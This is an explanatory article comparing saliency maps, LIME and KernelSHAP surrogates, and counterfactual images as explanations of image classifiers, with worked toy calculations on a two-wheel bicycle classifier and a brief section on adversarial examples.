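# Counterfactual and local surrogate explanations compared with saliency methods for image classifiers

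## Saliency maps, local surrogates and counterfactual images: what each one reports

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a deep neural network, assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". It stores what it learns from labelled examples in millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a photograph received a particular label. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining single decisions. A saliency map gives each pixel or small region of the image a score computed from the classifier's gradients or internal activations. A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the classifier on altered copies of one image. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the standard method for building one, hides parts of the image and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. A counterfactual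 image is a realistic, slightly altered version of the original that the classifier puts in a different class.

Saliency maps show where in the image the evidence for a class lies, local surrogates describe how the classifier's score responds to hiding a region, and counterfactual images show what change to the image would alter the decision. Comparing the methods takes some care because of these differences.

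### What the classifier puts out

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, the logit or unnormalised score $S_c$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The last step is the decision, which with many classes is usually the class with the highest probability. With two classes, the operator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the decision is "yes" when the probability is above it.

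An explanation can target any of these outputs, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 2.2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", so the probability of "dog" is 0.90. If a change to the image lowers the "cat" logit to −1 and leaves the "dog" logit alone, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.96, although the image contains no more evidence of a dog than before. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ran into this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated artificial images to match a class. They could raise the probability of the class just by lowering the scores of the other classes, so they used the logit instead.

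The probability of a class can also change without changing the predicted label. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recorded their network's output at each position. One map shows the probability of "pomeranian", which dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Another shows the most probable label, which stayed "pomeranian" for most positions but became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was in view. The probability map measures how much the face matters, and the label map adds which changes are large enough to alter the decision and which class replaces the original. This is close to a counterfactual, except that a photograph with a grey square over the dog's face is not realistic.

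### How the methods compute their scores

An attribution is an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution. Saliency maps and LIME's weights are both attributions.

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose score is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of pixel values. Here the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

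$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Since the absolute value removes the sign, a pixel that would lower the score when brightened looks the same as one that would raise it.

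A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, which causes trouble wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ is $u$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only reason why the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

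$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the derivative of the network's output $F$ with respect to input $i$, taken at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the actual input. In the example, a baseline of 0 gives the correct result, 1. The baseline represents the absence of evidence, and Sundararajan and colleagues propose a black image for object recognition. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient computations usually approximate the integral well enough. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets certain formal conditions, but others have since found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note these in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and prove uniqueness under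 different sets of conditions.

Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that is black in the photograph receives zero attribution if the baseline is also black, however heavily the classifier relies on that pixel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describe the zero baseline as often pathological because black pixels are themselves features.

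Grad-CAM works on the inside of the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score $y^c$, before the softmax, with respect to each feature map and average it over the $Z$ positions in the grid. The averages serve as weights for adding the maps together:

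$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU drops negative values, which probably belong to other classes in the picture. For VGG and AlexNet, the resulting grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 input. The averaging step also discards where in a feature map the gradient was large. Sarpong and Commey list this as a known failure of Grad-CAM, since the map can differ from what drove the prediction.

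Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took another route. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. One common version is the ε-rule:

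$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. Suppose a neuron has relevance 0.8 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1. With ε = 0, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2. In this form, the pixel relevances add up to the class score, taken after removing any final softmax layer, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* explains. A positive ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when the denominator is near zero, but some relevance is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 for the final classification layer. With that value, the same two inputs receive 0.48 and 0.16, and a fifth of the relevance is lost. LRP assigns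 positive relevance to evidence for the class and negative relevance to evidence against it.

Occlusion is what Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, the attribution of a region $p$ is the drop in output when something else takes its place:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion covers part of the image with a fill value, which may be grey, the mean colour, a blur or generated content. It needs no access to gradients or activations, so strictly speaking it does not produce a saliency map, but comparisons often count it among the saliency methods. Its results can differ from what the network's activations suggest. On a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network responded to text on the bodywork, but hiding a wheel lowered the class probability most.

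The same loose usage extends to LIME. It divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and treats each patch as one feature. Displayed on those patches, the surrogate's weights look like any other heatmap. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) cites work that uses LIME to draw saliency maps. *EVO-LRP* (2025) lists LIME among the methods for generating heatmaps and uses it as a benchmark for LRP. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) evaluates it alongside the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. A study that reports results for "saliency methods" may therefore include LIME.

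Although their maps share a colour scheme, Grad-CAM and occlusion get their values from the classifier itself, while LIME gets its values from the surrogate. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that a LIME map is therefore meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the classifier well. That study, which examined models of image authenticity judgments, measured the surrogate's fit for each image and used it to interpret the LIME maps.

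### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

Take an image of a bicycle with three superpixels: the front wheel, the back wheel and the frame. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ equal 1 when the corresponding superpixel is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The classifier's score is

$$f(z) = 0.9 \times z_1 \times z_2$$

and the class is "yes" (a bicycle) when the score exceeds 0.5. This classifier needs both wheels and ignores the frame. With everything visible the score is 0.9 and the answer is "yes".

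To compute the gradient, let each $z$ also take values between 0 and 1, as if the superpixel could fade. The derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $0.9 \times z_2$, which is 0.9 when all three superpixels are visible. By symmetry, the derivative with respect to $z_2$ is also 0.9. The derivative with respect to $z_3$ is 0 because $z_3$ does not appear in the formula.

Occlusion compares the score for the full image with the score after hiding one superpixel. Hiding the front wheel reduces the score to $0.9 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$, a drop of 0.9, and hiding the back wheel causes the same drop. Hiding the frame does not change the score.

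Integrated gradients starts from the all-hidden image as its baseline and fades in all three superpixels together, so each has the same value $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $z_1$ along this path is $0.9\alpha$, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives $z_1$ an attribution of 0.45. The back wheel also gets 0.45, and the frame gets 0.

| Method | Front wheel | Back wheel | Frame | What the numbers measure |
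|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Rate at which the score falls as one superpixel starts to fade |
| Occlusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Drop in the score when one superpixel disappears and the others stay |
| Integrated gradients, from the all-hidden image | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | Share of the rise from 0 to 0.9 as everything appears together |

All of these rows are correct, but a reader can go wrong by mistaking one quantity for another. The occlusion values add up to 1.8, twice the score, so they cannot be shares of it. The integrated gradients do add up to 0.9, but hiding the front wheel lowers the score to 0, not by the 0.45 that a reader might infer from them. A different classifier, with the score $0.45 z_1 + 0.45 z_2$, has the same integrated gradients, and there hiding a wheel does lower the score by 0.45.

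Gradient and occlusion agree here only because the score changes at a constant rate as a single wheel fades. They disagree on the function that levels off at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, but replacing $x$ with 0 lowers the output by 1.

The baseline affects the attributions as much as the method does. If integrated gradients starts from an image in which the front wheel is already visible, the front wheel gets 0 and the back wheel gets the entire 0.9, because adding the back wheel completes the bicycle. Sarpong and Commey work through almost the same case, a plain product of two features, and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

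The threshold of 0.5 has played no part in any of this. It enters with the counterfactual. Hiding either wheel takes the score to 0 and the answer to "no", so there are two equally small changes that alter the decision, and hiding the frame is not one of them. If superpixels can fade, it is enough for the front wheel to fade to 5/9 of full visibility, where the score reaches 0.5 and no longer exceeds it. Lower the threshold to 0.3 and the wheel has to fade to 1/3. The attributions stay the same throughout, because they describe the score and the counterfactual describes the decision. (Real counterfactual methods search for a natural-looking image rather than a faded patch.)

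### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what the classifier computes. If a bicycle classifier relies on the wheels and ignores the frame, a faithful map marks both wheels and leaves the frame dark.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. The unfaithful map might be plausible, since the frame is the middle of the bicycle and most people would expect it to matter. A faithful map looks wrong when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Dembinsky and colleagues built such classifiers by pasting pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and, in one version of the data, adding a coloured square in the top left corner that matched the class up to 95 per cent of the time. The networks learned to use the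 square, so a map that highlights it is faithful, but it is implausible to anyone who expects the garment to be highlighted.

Plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks to keep their gradient maps on the garment, the share of attribution that fell there rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class improved by at most 1.6 points on average. In one case, the shortcut, a square, matched the class 95 per cent of the time and the training combined several objectives. The network came to rely more on the garment and its maps became more plausible, but their measured faithfulness fell for the methods tested, including LIME. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that training moved the explanations further towards the garment than it moved the network.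 The dataset was artificial, and natural shortcuts may behave differently.

Clinicians mostly want to know whether a map marks plausible signs of disease, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, points to the risk that they will assume a plausible map is also faithful to the classifier. Scores based on hand-drawn boxes can lead to the same mistake, because a map scores well if it lands on the object, whether or not the classifier used the object. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) measured localisation and faithfulness separately and found that some methods were highly faithful but poor at localisation.

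An explanation is stable if it changes little when it is recomputed or when the input changes slightly. For the function that levels off at $x = 1$, the gradient is unstable near that point. It drops from 1 at $x = 0.99$ to 0 at $x = 1.01$, although the output only rises from 0.99 to 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 is stable here, giving 0.99 and 1 at the same two points. LIME's explanations can also vary because it samples at random. Chou and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, list this source of variation along with the choice of how close the samples lie to the original and differences between data points. Stability alone is not enough, because a method that always marks the centre of the picture is perfectly stable without explaining anything.

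An explanation is actionable if someone can use it to obtain a different result. In the standard example, described by Chou and colleagues, a loan applicant learns that she would have received the loan with an income above 15,000 dollars. This gives her a target, which a list of feature weights does not. For images, actionability depends on who is using the explanation. The same review mentions X-ray classifiers that learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the picture. If a counterfactual image without the token received a different diagnosis, it would show a developer what to repair. The patient could not use it, because removing the token changes the classifier's output but not the disease. Chou and colleagues make a similar objection to the model-agnostic counterfactual algorithms they surveyed, which lacked a formal account of cause and effect and so could present a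 correlation as something worth changing.

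## How LIME fits a linear surrogate to an image classifier

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains single predictions of any classifier without using its internals. For images, LIME's linear model uses superpixels as features instead of pixels because a person has to be able to recognise the features.

### The steps

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
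2. Draw random masks. A mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per superpixel, where 1 keeps the superpixel and 0 hides it.
3. Make a copy of the image for each mask and paint the fill value over the hidden superpixels.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
5. Give each copy a sample weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
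6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the masks. Copies with a large sample weight count for more.
7. Show the superpixels with the largest coefficients.

LIME fits a separate linear model for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on Google's Inception network with a photograph whose top three predicted classes were "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic. The superpixels that LIME selected for "electric guitar" covered the fretboard, which suggested why the network had confused the two instruments.

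LIME normally uses the probability rather than the logit, so a superpixel can get a positive coefficient for "dog" only because hiding it raises the "cat" logit.

### The objective

In the notation of the bicycle classifier, where $z$ records which superpixels are visible, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

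- $x$ is the original image, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of sampled masks, and $x_z$ is the copy of the image that mask $z$ produces.
- $f(x_z)$ is the classifier's probability for the class on that copy.
- $g$ is a candidate surrogate from the family $G$. For linear surrogates, $g(z) = \sum_i w_i z_i$, with one coefficient $w_i$ per superpixel.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the sample weight.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated surrogates.
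- $\xi(x)$ is the explanation, the surrogate for which the total is smallest.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the sample weight to $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A small width makes the weight fall off quickly with distance. Their penalty is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, so a person never has to read more than $K$. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly would take too long, so they selected superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes coefficients to zero, and then refitted the coefficients of the selected superpixels by least squares.

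### The settings of the released code

The image code in the LIME package departs from the paper in several places.

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Released image code |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift (kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2) |
| Fill value | Grey | Mean colour of each superpixel |
| Masks | Choose the number of draws evenly, then draw superpixels to keep | Flip a fair coin for each superpixel |
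| Number of samples | Left open for images | 1,000, including the original |
| Distance | Straight-line (L2) | Cosine distance between masks |
| Sample weight | $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | $\sqrt{\exp(-D^2/0.25^2)}$ |
| Linear model | At most $K$ coefficients, no intercept | Ridge regression with penalty 1, all superpixels, with an intercept |
| Superpixels shown | 10 in the guitar example | 5, positive coefficients only |

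The package's official reference gives the same number of samples, distance and kernel width. Quickshift groups pixels that are close in both position and colour. The default fill is each superpixel's own mean colour, although a comment in the code describes it as the mean colour of the whole image.

Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error, which discourages large coefficients. With 1,000 samples, a penalty of 1 shrinks the coefficients by only about 1 per cent. By default, the limit of $K$ coefficients has no effect, because the code allows up to 100,000 features and so keeps every superpixel.

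The package can also tint supporting superpixels green and opposing ones red. The strength of the tint does not depend on the coefficient, so a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.04 can look as important as one with 0.4. The developers of VisuaLIME, another implementation, call this colouring "somewhat misleading".

### Few samples are close to the original

The cosine distance between a mask and the original depends only on how many superpixels are visible. With $v$ visible out of $d$, it is

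$$D = 1 - \sqrt{v/d}$$

At the default kernel width, the original image has a sample weight of 1. A copy with three quarters of its superpixels visible has a weight of 0.87, one with half has 0.50, and one with a quarter has 0.14.

Most copies have about half of their superpixels hidden, because a coin flip decides whether to hide each one. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of an indigo bunting that quickshift divided into 84 superpixels. With 84 coin flips, about 19 masks in 20 leave between 33 and 51 superpixels visible, and their sample weights only range from 0.33 to 0.68. Fewer than one run in a thousand would include a random mask that hides fewer than 20 superpixels. The kernel is meant to make the surrogate local by giving more weight to copies close to the original, but the sample contains almost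 no such copies apart from the original itself.

Rashid and colleagues propose drawing masks so that each number of visible superpixels occurs equally often, then multiplying the sample weights by a correction factor to keep the rare masks from biasing the fit. The 2016 paper described a similar way of drawing masks.

### The bicycle classifier again

The toy classifier from the previous section has the score $f(z) = 0.9 \times z_1 \times z_2$, which is 0.9 when both wheels are present and 0 otherwise, regardless of the frame. Three superpixels give only eight masks, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling. Suppose all eight have the same sample weight and the linear model has an intercept but no penalty.

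The coefficient of a superpixel is then the average score over the four masks that show it, minus the average over the four that hide it. For the front wheel, the averages are $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45$ and 0, which gives a coefficient of 0.45. The back wheel also gets 0.45. For the frame both averages are 0.225, so its coefficient is 0. The intercept is whatever makes the average prediction equal the average score of 0.225, namely $0.225 - 0.45/2 - 0.45/2 = -0.225$. The surrogate is

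$$g(z) = -0.225 + 0.45 z_1 + 0.45 z_2$$

Each row below covers two masks, one with the frame and one without.

| Visible wheels | Classifier | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Front only | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |
| Back only | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.225 | 0.225 |

The surrogate gives 0.675 for the original image, compared with the classifier's 0.9, and gives a negative "probability" when both wheels are hidden. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The squared differences between the surrogate's and classifier's scores add up to 0.405, and the squared deviations of the classifier's scores from their mean add up to 1.215, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.405/1.215 = 2/3$.

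(The intercept matters. Without one, as in the paper's formula, the same eight masks give each wheel 0.3375 and the frame −0.1125, so the frame would appear to be evidence against a bicycle.)

No choice of coefficients removes these errors, because a linear model gives each superpixel a fixed contribution regardless of which others are visible. In this classifier, the front wheel adds 0.9 to the score when the back wheel is visible and nothing when the back wheel is hidden. The coefficient of 0.45 averages the two and is wrong in both cases. LIME's developers recommend interpreting a coefficient by subtracting it from the predicted probability. For a hidden front wheel, that gives $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$, but the classifier's actual score is 0.

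### Different classifiers with the same coefficients

LIME fits the same coefficients to two other classifiers, one in which each wheel independently adds 0.45 to the score and one in which a single wheel is enough for the full score.

| Classifier | Coefficient of each wheel | Intercept | Surrogate on the original | $R^2$ | True score with the front wheel hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wheels needed: $0.9 z_1 z_2$ | 0.45 | −0.225 | 0.675 | 2/3 | 0 |
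| Each wheel adds its part: $0.45 z_1 + 0.45 z_2$ | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 |
| One wheel is enough: $0.9(z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2)$ | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1.125 | 2/3 | 0.9 |

The frame gets 0 each time, so the three heatmaps are identical. They would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when a wheel disappears. A poor fit at least shows that something is wrong, but $R^2$ alone cannot distinguish the first classifier from the third. A reader would need the intercept or the surrogate's prediction for the original image to tell them apart. The LIME code returns all of these numbers, but a heatmap doesn't show them.

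Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing the user that estimate. It covers only masked copies, weighted by the kernel, so a surrogate that fits them well can still be wrong on other inputs. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, recommend measuring the error around the image, around the nearest decision boundary and over the whole dataset. In the toy example, the surrogate's score is off by 0.225 for every mask, but it puts all eight masks on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold.

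### KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a family of attributions based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player receives their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined.

For the bicycle, the players are the superpixels and the payoff is the score of 0.9. All the superpixels start hidden and appear one at a time in random order. In half of the orders the front wheel appears after the back wheel and adds 0.9 to the score, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The back wheel also gets 0.45 and the frame gets 0.

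Computing Shapley values directly requires a score for every mask, and 84 superpixels have about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ masks. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME that estimates the values by regression. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already shown that Shapley values fit LIME's framework if the sample weights take a particular form. For a mask with $v$ of $d$ superpixels visible, the weight is

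$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{v}\,v\,(d-v)}$$

where $\binom{d}{v}$ is the number of masks with $v$ visible superpixels. The weight is infinite when everything is visible or everything is hidden, so the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on those two images.

In the toy example, this forces the intercept to be 0 and the coefficients to add up to 0.9. The other six masks each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit to them gives coefficients of 0.45, 0.45 and 0. These are the same as before, but the surrogate now gives 0.9 for the original image. However, with exactly one wheel visible, it predicts 0.45 where the classifier gives 0, which is twice the earlier error. KernelSHAP is constrained to match the classifier on the original image, so that match is not evidence of a good fit anywhere else. The three classifiers in the table above also become harder to tell apart, because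 KernelSHAP returns the same coefficients and intercept for all of them.

The two sets of sample weights give the same coefficients here because the score has no interactions among more than two superpixels. If the classifier also required the frame, with a score of $0.9 z_1 z_2 z_3$, equal weights would give each superpixel 0.225, for a total of 0.675. KernelSHAP weights would give each 0.3, for a total of 0.9.

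KernelSHAP puts most weight on masks that show or hide nearly everything. With 84 superpixels, the masks that show exactly one have a combined weight about 21 times that of the masks that show exactly 42. LIME chooses superpixels by coin flip, so most of its masks show about half of them. Rashid and colleagues note that most of these masks are among the least important for the Shapley value. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), KernelSHAP's approximation assumes that features are independent and the model is linear.

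### What the user chooses

Each coefficient describes one superpixel, so its meaning depends on the superpixel's boundaries. If the segmentation puts both wheels and the road between them into one superpixel, the bicycle classifier becomes linear, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 0.9, and $R^2$ rises to 1. If the segmentation instead splits the front wheel into two halves and the classifier needs both, the two halves and the rear wheel get 0.225 each under equal weights, and $R^2$ falls to 3/7. With KernelSHAP, each of these three pieces gets 0.3, so the front wheel's total rises from 0.45 to 0.6 only because the wheel is split in two.

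Rashid and colleagues tested finer segmentations on a photograph of a hyena, using 1,000 samples and averaging over 10 runs. With 50 superpixels, some regions stood out in the heatmap. As the number of superpixels rose to 200, the classifier's outputs varied less between masks, and the coefficients became small and nearly uniform. The experiment filled masked superpixels with their mean colour, which may have contributed to this effect, since a small patch often resembles its mean colour.

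Automatic segmentation also ignores what the image shows. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, point out that one superpixel can contain parts of different objects, especially in medical images and where objects overlap. Noise and patterns such as zebra stripes disrupt superpixel boundaries. Their tool lets users outline regions by hand before an algorithm subdivides them.

Even well-drawn superpixels can only show which regions matter to a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain. Hryniewska and colleagues encountered a similar limit with a skin-lesion classifier that was about 65 per cent accurate over seven classes. It gave one lesion a 55 per cent probability of being a melanocytic nevus, a common mole. After they edited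 the lesion's colour, the classifier predicted a benign keratosis-like lesion with 99.8 per cent probability. LIME could have marked the lesion as important, but could not have shown that its colour mattered.

**Fill value.** A superpixel's coefficient measures the effect of showing the original superpixel instead of the fill, so the fill value plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. Replacing a patch of clear sky with its mean colour barely changes the image, so the patch's coefficient will be close to 0 even if the classifier relies on the sky.

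In the toy example, suppose a hidden wheel remains half visible under the fill, so that its $z$ is 0.5 instead of 0. The classifier then gives 0.45 with one wheel hidden and 0.225 with both hidden. Under equal weights, each wheel's coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.34 and $R^2$ rises from 0.67 to 0.95. The classifier still multiplies the two $z$ values, but the linear fit improves because the copies are now more like the original.

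For the indigo bunting image, Rashid and colleagues found that most of the classifier's outputs stayed high under mean-colour fill, whereas black fill produced outputs across the whole range and so gave the regression more variation to fit. The explanation from black fill is not necessarily more faithful, because a photograph full of black patches is unlike ordinary training data and the classifier may be reacting to the patches themselves. Hryniewska and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which LIME's altered samples differed clearly from the training data.

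The kernel width determines which comparisons the coefficient averages over. With the default width of 0.25 and no penalty, the toy example's eight masks give a coefficient of 0.69 for each wheel and 0.01 for the frame, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The wheels' coefficients approach 0.9, the same result as occlusion, as the width shrinks, and 0.45 as it grows.

Software packages differ widely in the kernel width they use. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original LIME code, has a default width of 25. Cosine distances between masks never exceed 1, so all sample weights then lie between 0.999 and 1, and the wheels get 0.45 instead of 0.69. DEEL-AI's implementation uses a width of 45 with Euclidean distance, and widths for different distances cannot be compared directly. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give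 "opposite explanations". Two LIME maps are therefore comparable only if they use the same distance and width, which a paper that names only the method does not specify.

More samples reduce the variation between runs caused by drawing masks at random, but they do not help a linear model represent an interaction. The toy calculation used every possible mask and still reached an $R^2$ of only 2/3.

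When there are fewer samples than superpixels, only the ridge penalty makes the solution unique. This happens with DEEL-AI's default of 150 samples if an image has 200 superpixels. Sokol and Flach note that LIME comes with no guidance on how many samples a stable explanation requires, and that image segmentation can also be random, in which case the features may differ from run to run.

### Access and cost

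LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a random forest as well as on a neural network. It also works on a remote service that returns probabilities but does not disclose its weights, where gradients and Grad-CAM are unavailable. Sokol and Flach point out that the released code requires probabilities because it fits a regression. The general method could also use yes-or-no answers. For the bicycle, with a threshold of 0.5 and equal weights, the wheels would then get 0.5 each.

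At its default settings, LIME runs the classifier 1,000 times to explain one image. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients usually takes a few hundred passes at most. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network, while explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples took them less than 3 seconds. Faster hardware has since shortened such times, but it speeds up gradient methods too.

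Explaining several classes slightly reduces the difference in computation between LIME and gradient methods. Every query returns the probabilities of all classes, so LIME can reuse the same 1,000 outputs and only needs to fit another linear model for each class. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each class. By default, the LIME code explains the five most probable classes.

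## How counterfactual images are generated

A counterfactual image must change the classifier's decision, stay close to the original and look realistic. As a search for a new image $x'$, starting from the original $x$, this is

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = c' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two images, $C(x')$ is the class that the classifier assigns to $x'$, $c'$ is the target class, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly come from the same source as the data. A computer can calculate $d$ and $C(x')$ directly, but nobody has a formula for $\mathcal{M}$, and the methods differ mostly in what they use in its place.

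### Distance and decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations of automated decisions such as loan refusals. Their search turns the condition on the decision into a penalty:

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the classifier's output and $y'$ is the output that the search aims for. In practice, the search finds the best $x'$ for a fixed $\lambda$, then increases $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. This resembles training a classifier, except that the weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the input. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, which together give a more varied explanation.

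The choice of distance affects which counterfactual image is generated. In the toy bicycle classifier, fading one wheel to 5/9 (0.556) or both wheels to 0.745 lowers the score to the threshold.

| Change | Sum of squared changes | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|
| One wheel fades to 0.556 | 0.198 | 0.444 |
| Both wheels fade to 0.745 | 0.130 | 0.509 |

Squared distance favours a small change to both wheels, while absolute distance favours a larger change to only one. Wachter and colleagues recommend absolute distance, with the change in each feature divided by how much that feature normally varies, because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanations easier to read.

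Neither solution is a picture of a real bicycle, since wheels do not fade. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with data on law students, where a small network predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, coded as 0 or 1. For one student, the search returned a race of 0.3. They fixed this by running the search with race set to 0, then to 1, and keeping the closer result. A person can list the permitted values for the few columns of a table, but such a list doesn't help with images, because any single pixel value is permitted and only certain combinations look like a photograph.

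### Adversarial examples

If $x'$ is not required to lie on the data manifold, the search usually finds an adversarial example, an input with changes, often invisible, that make the classifier err without meaningfully altering what the input shows. DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name" and suggested that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers could describe that space.

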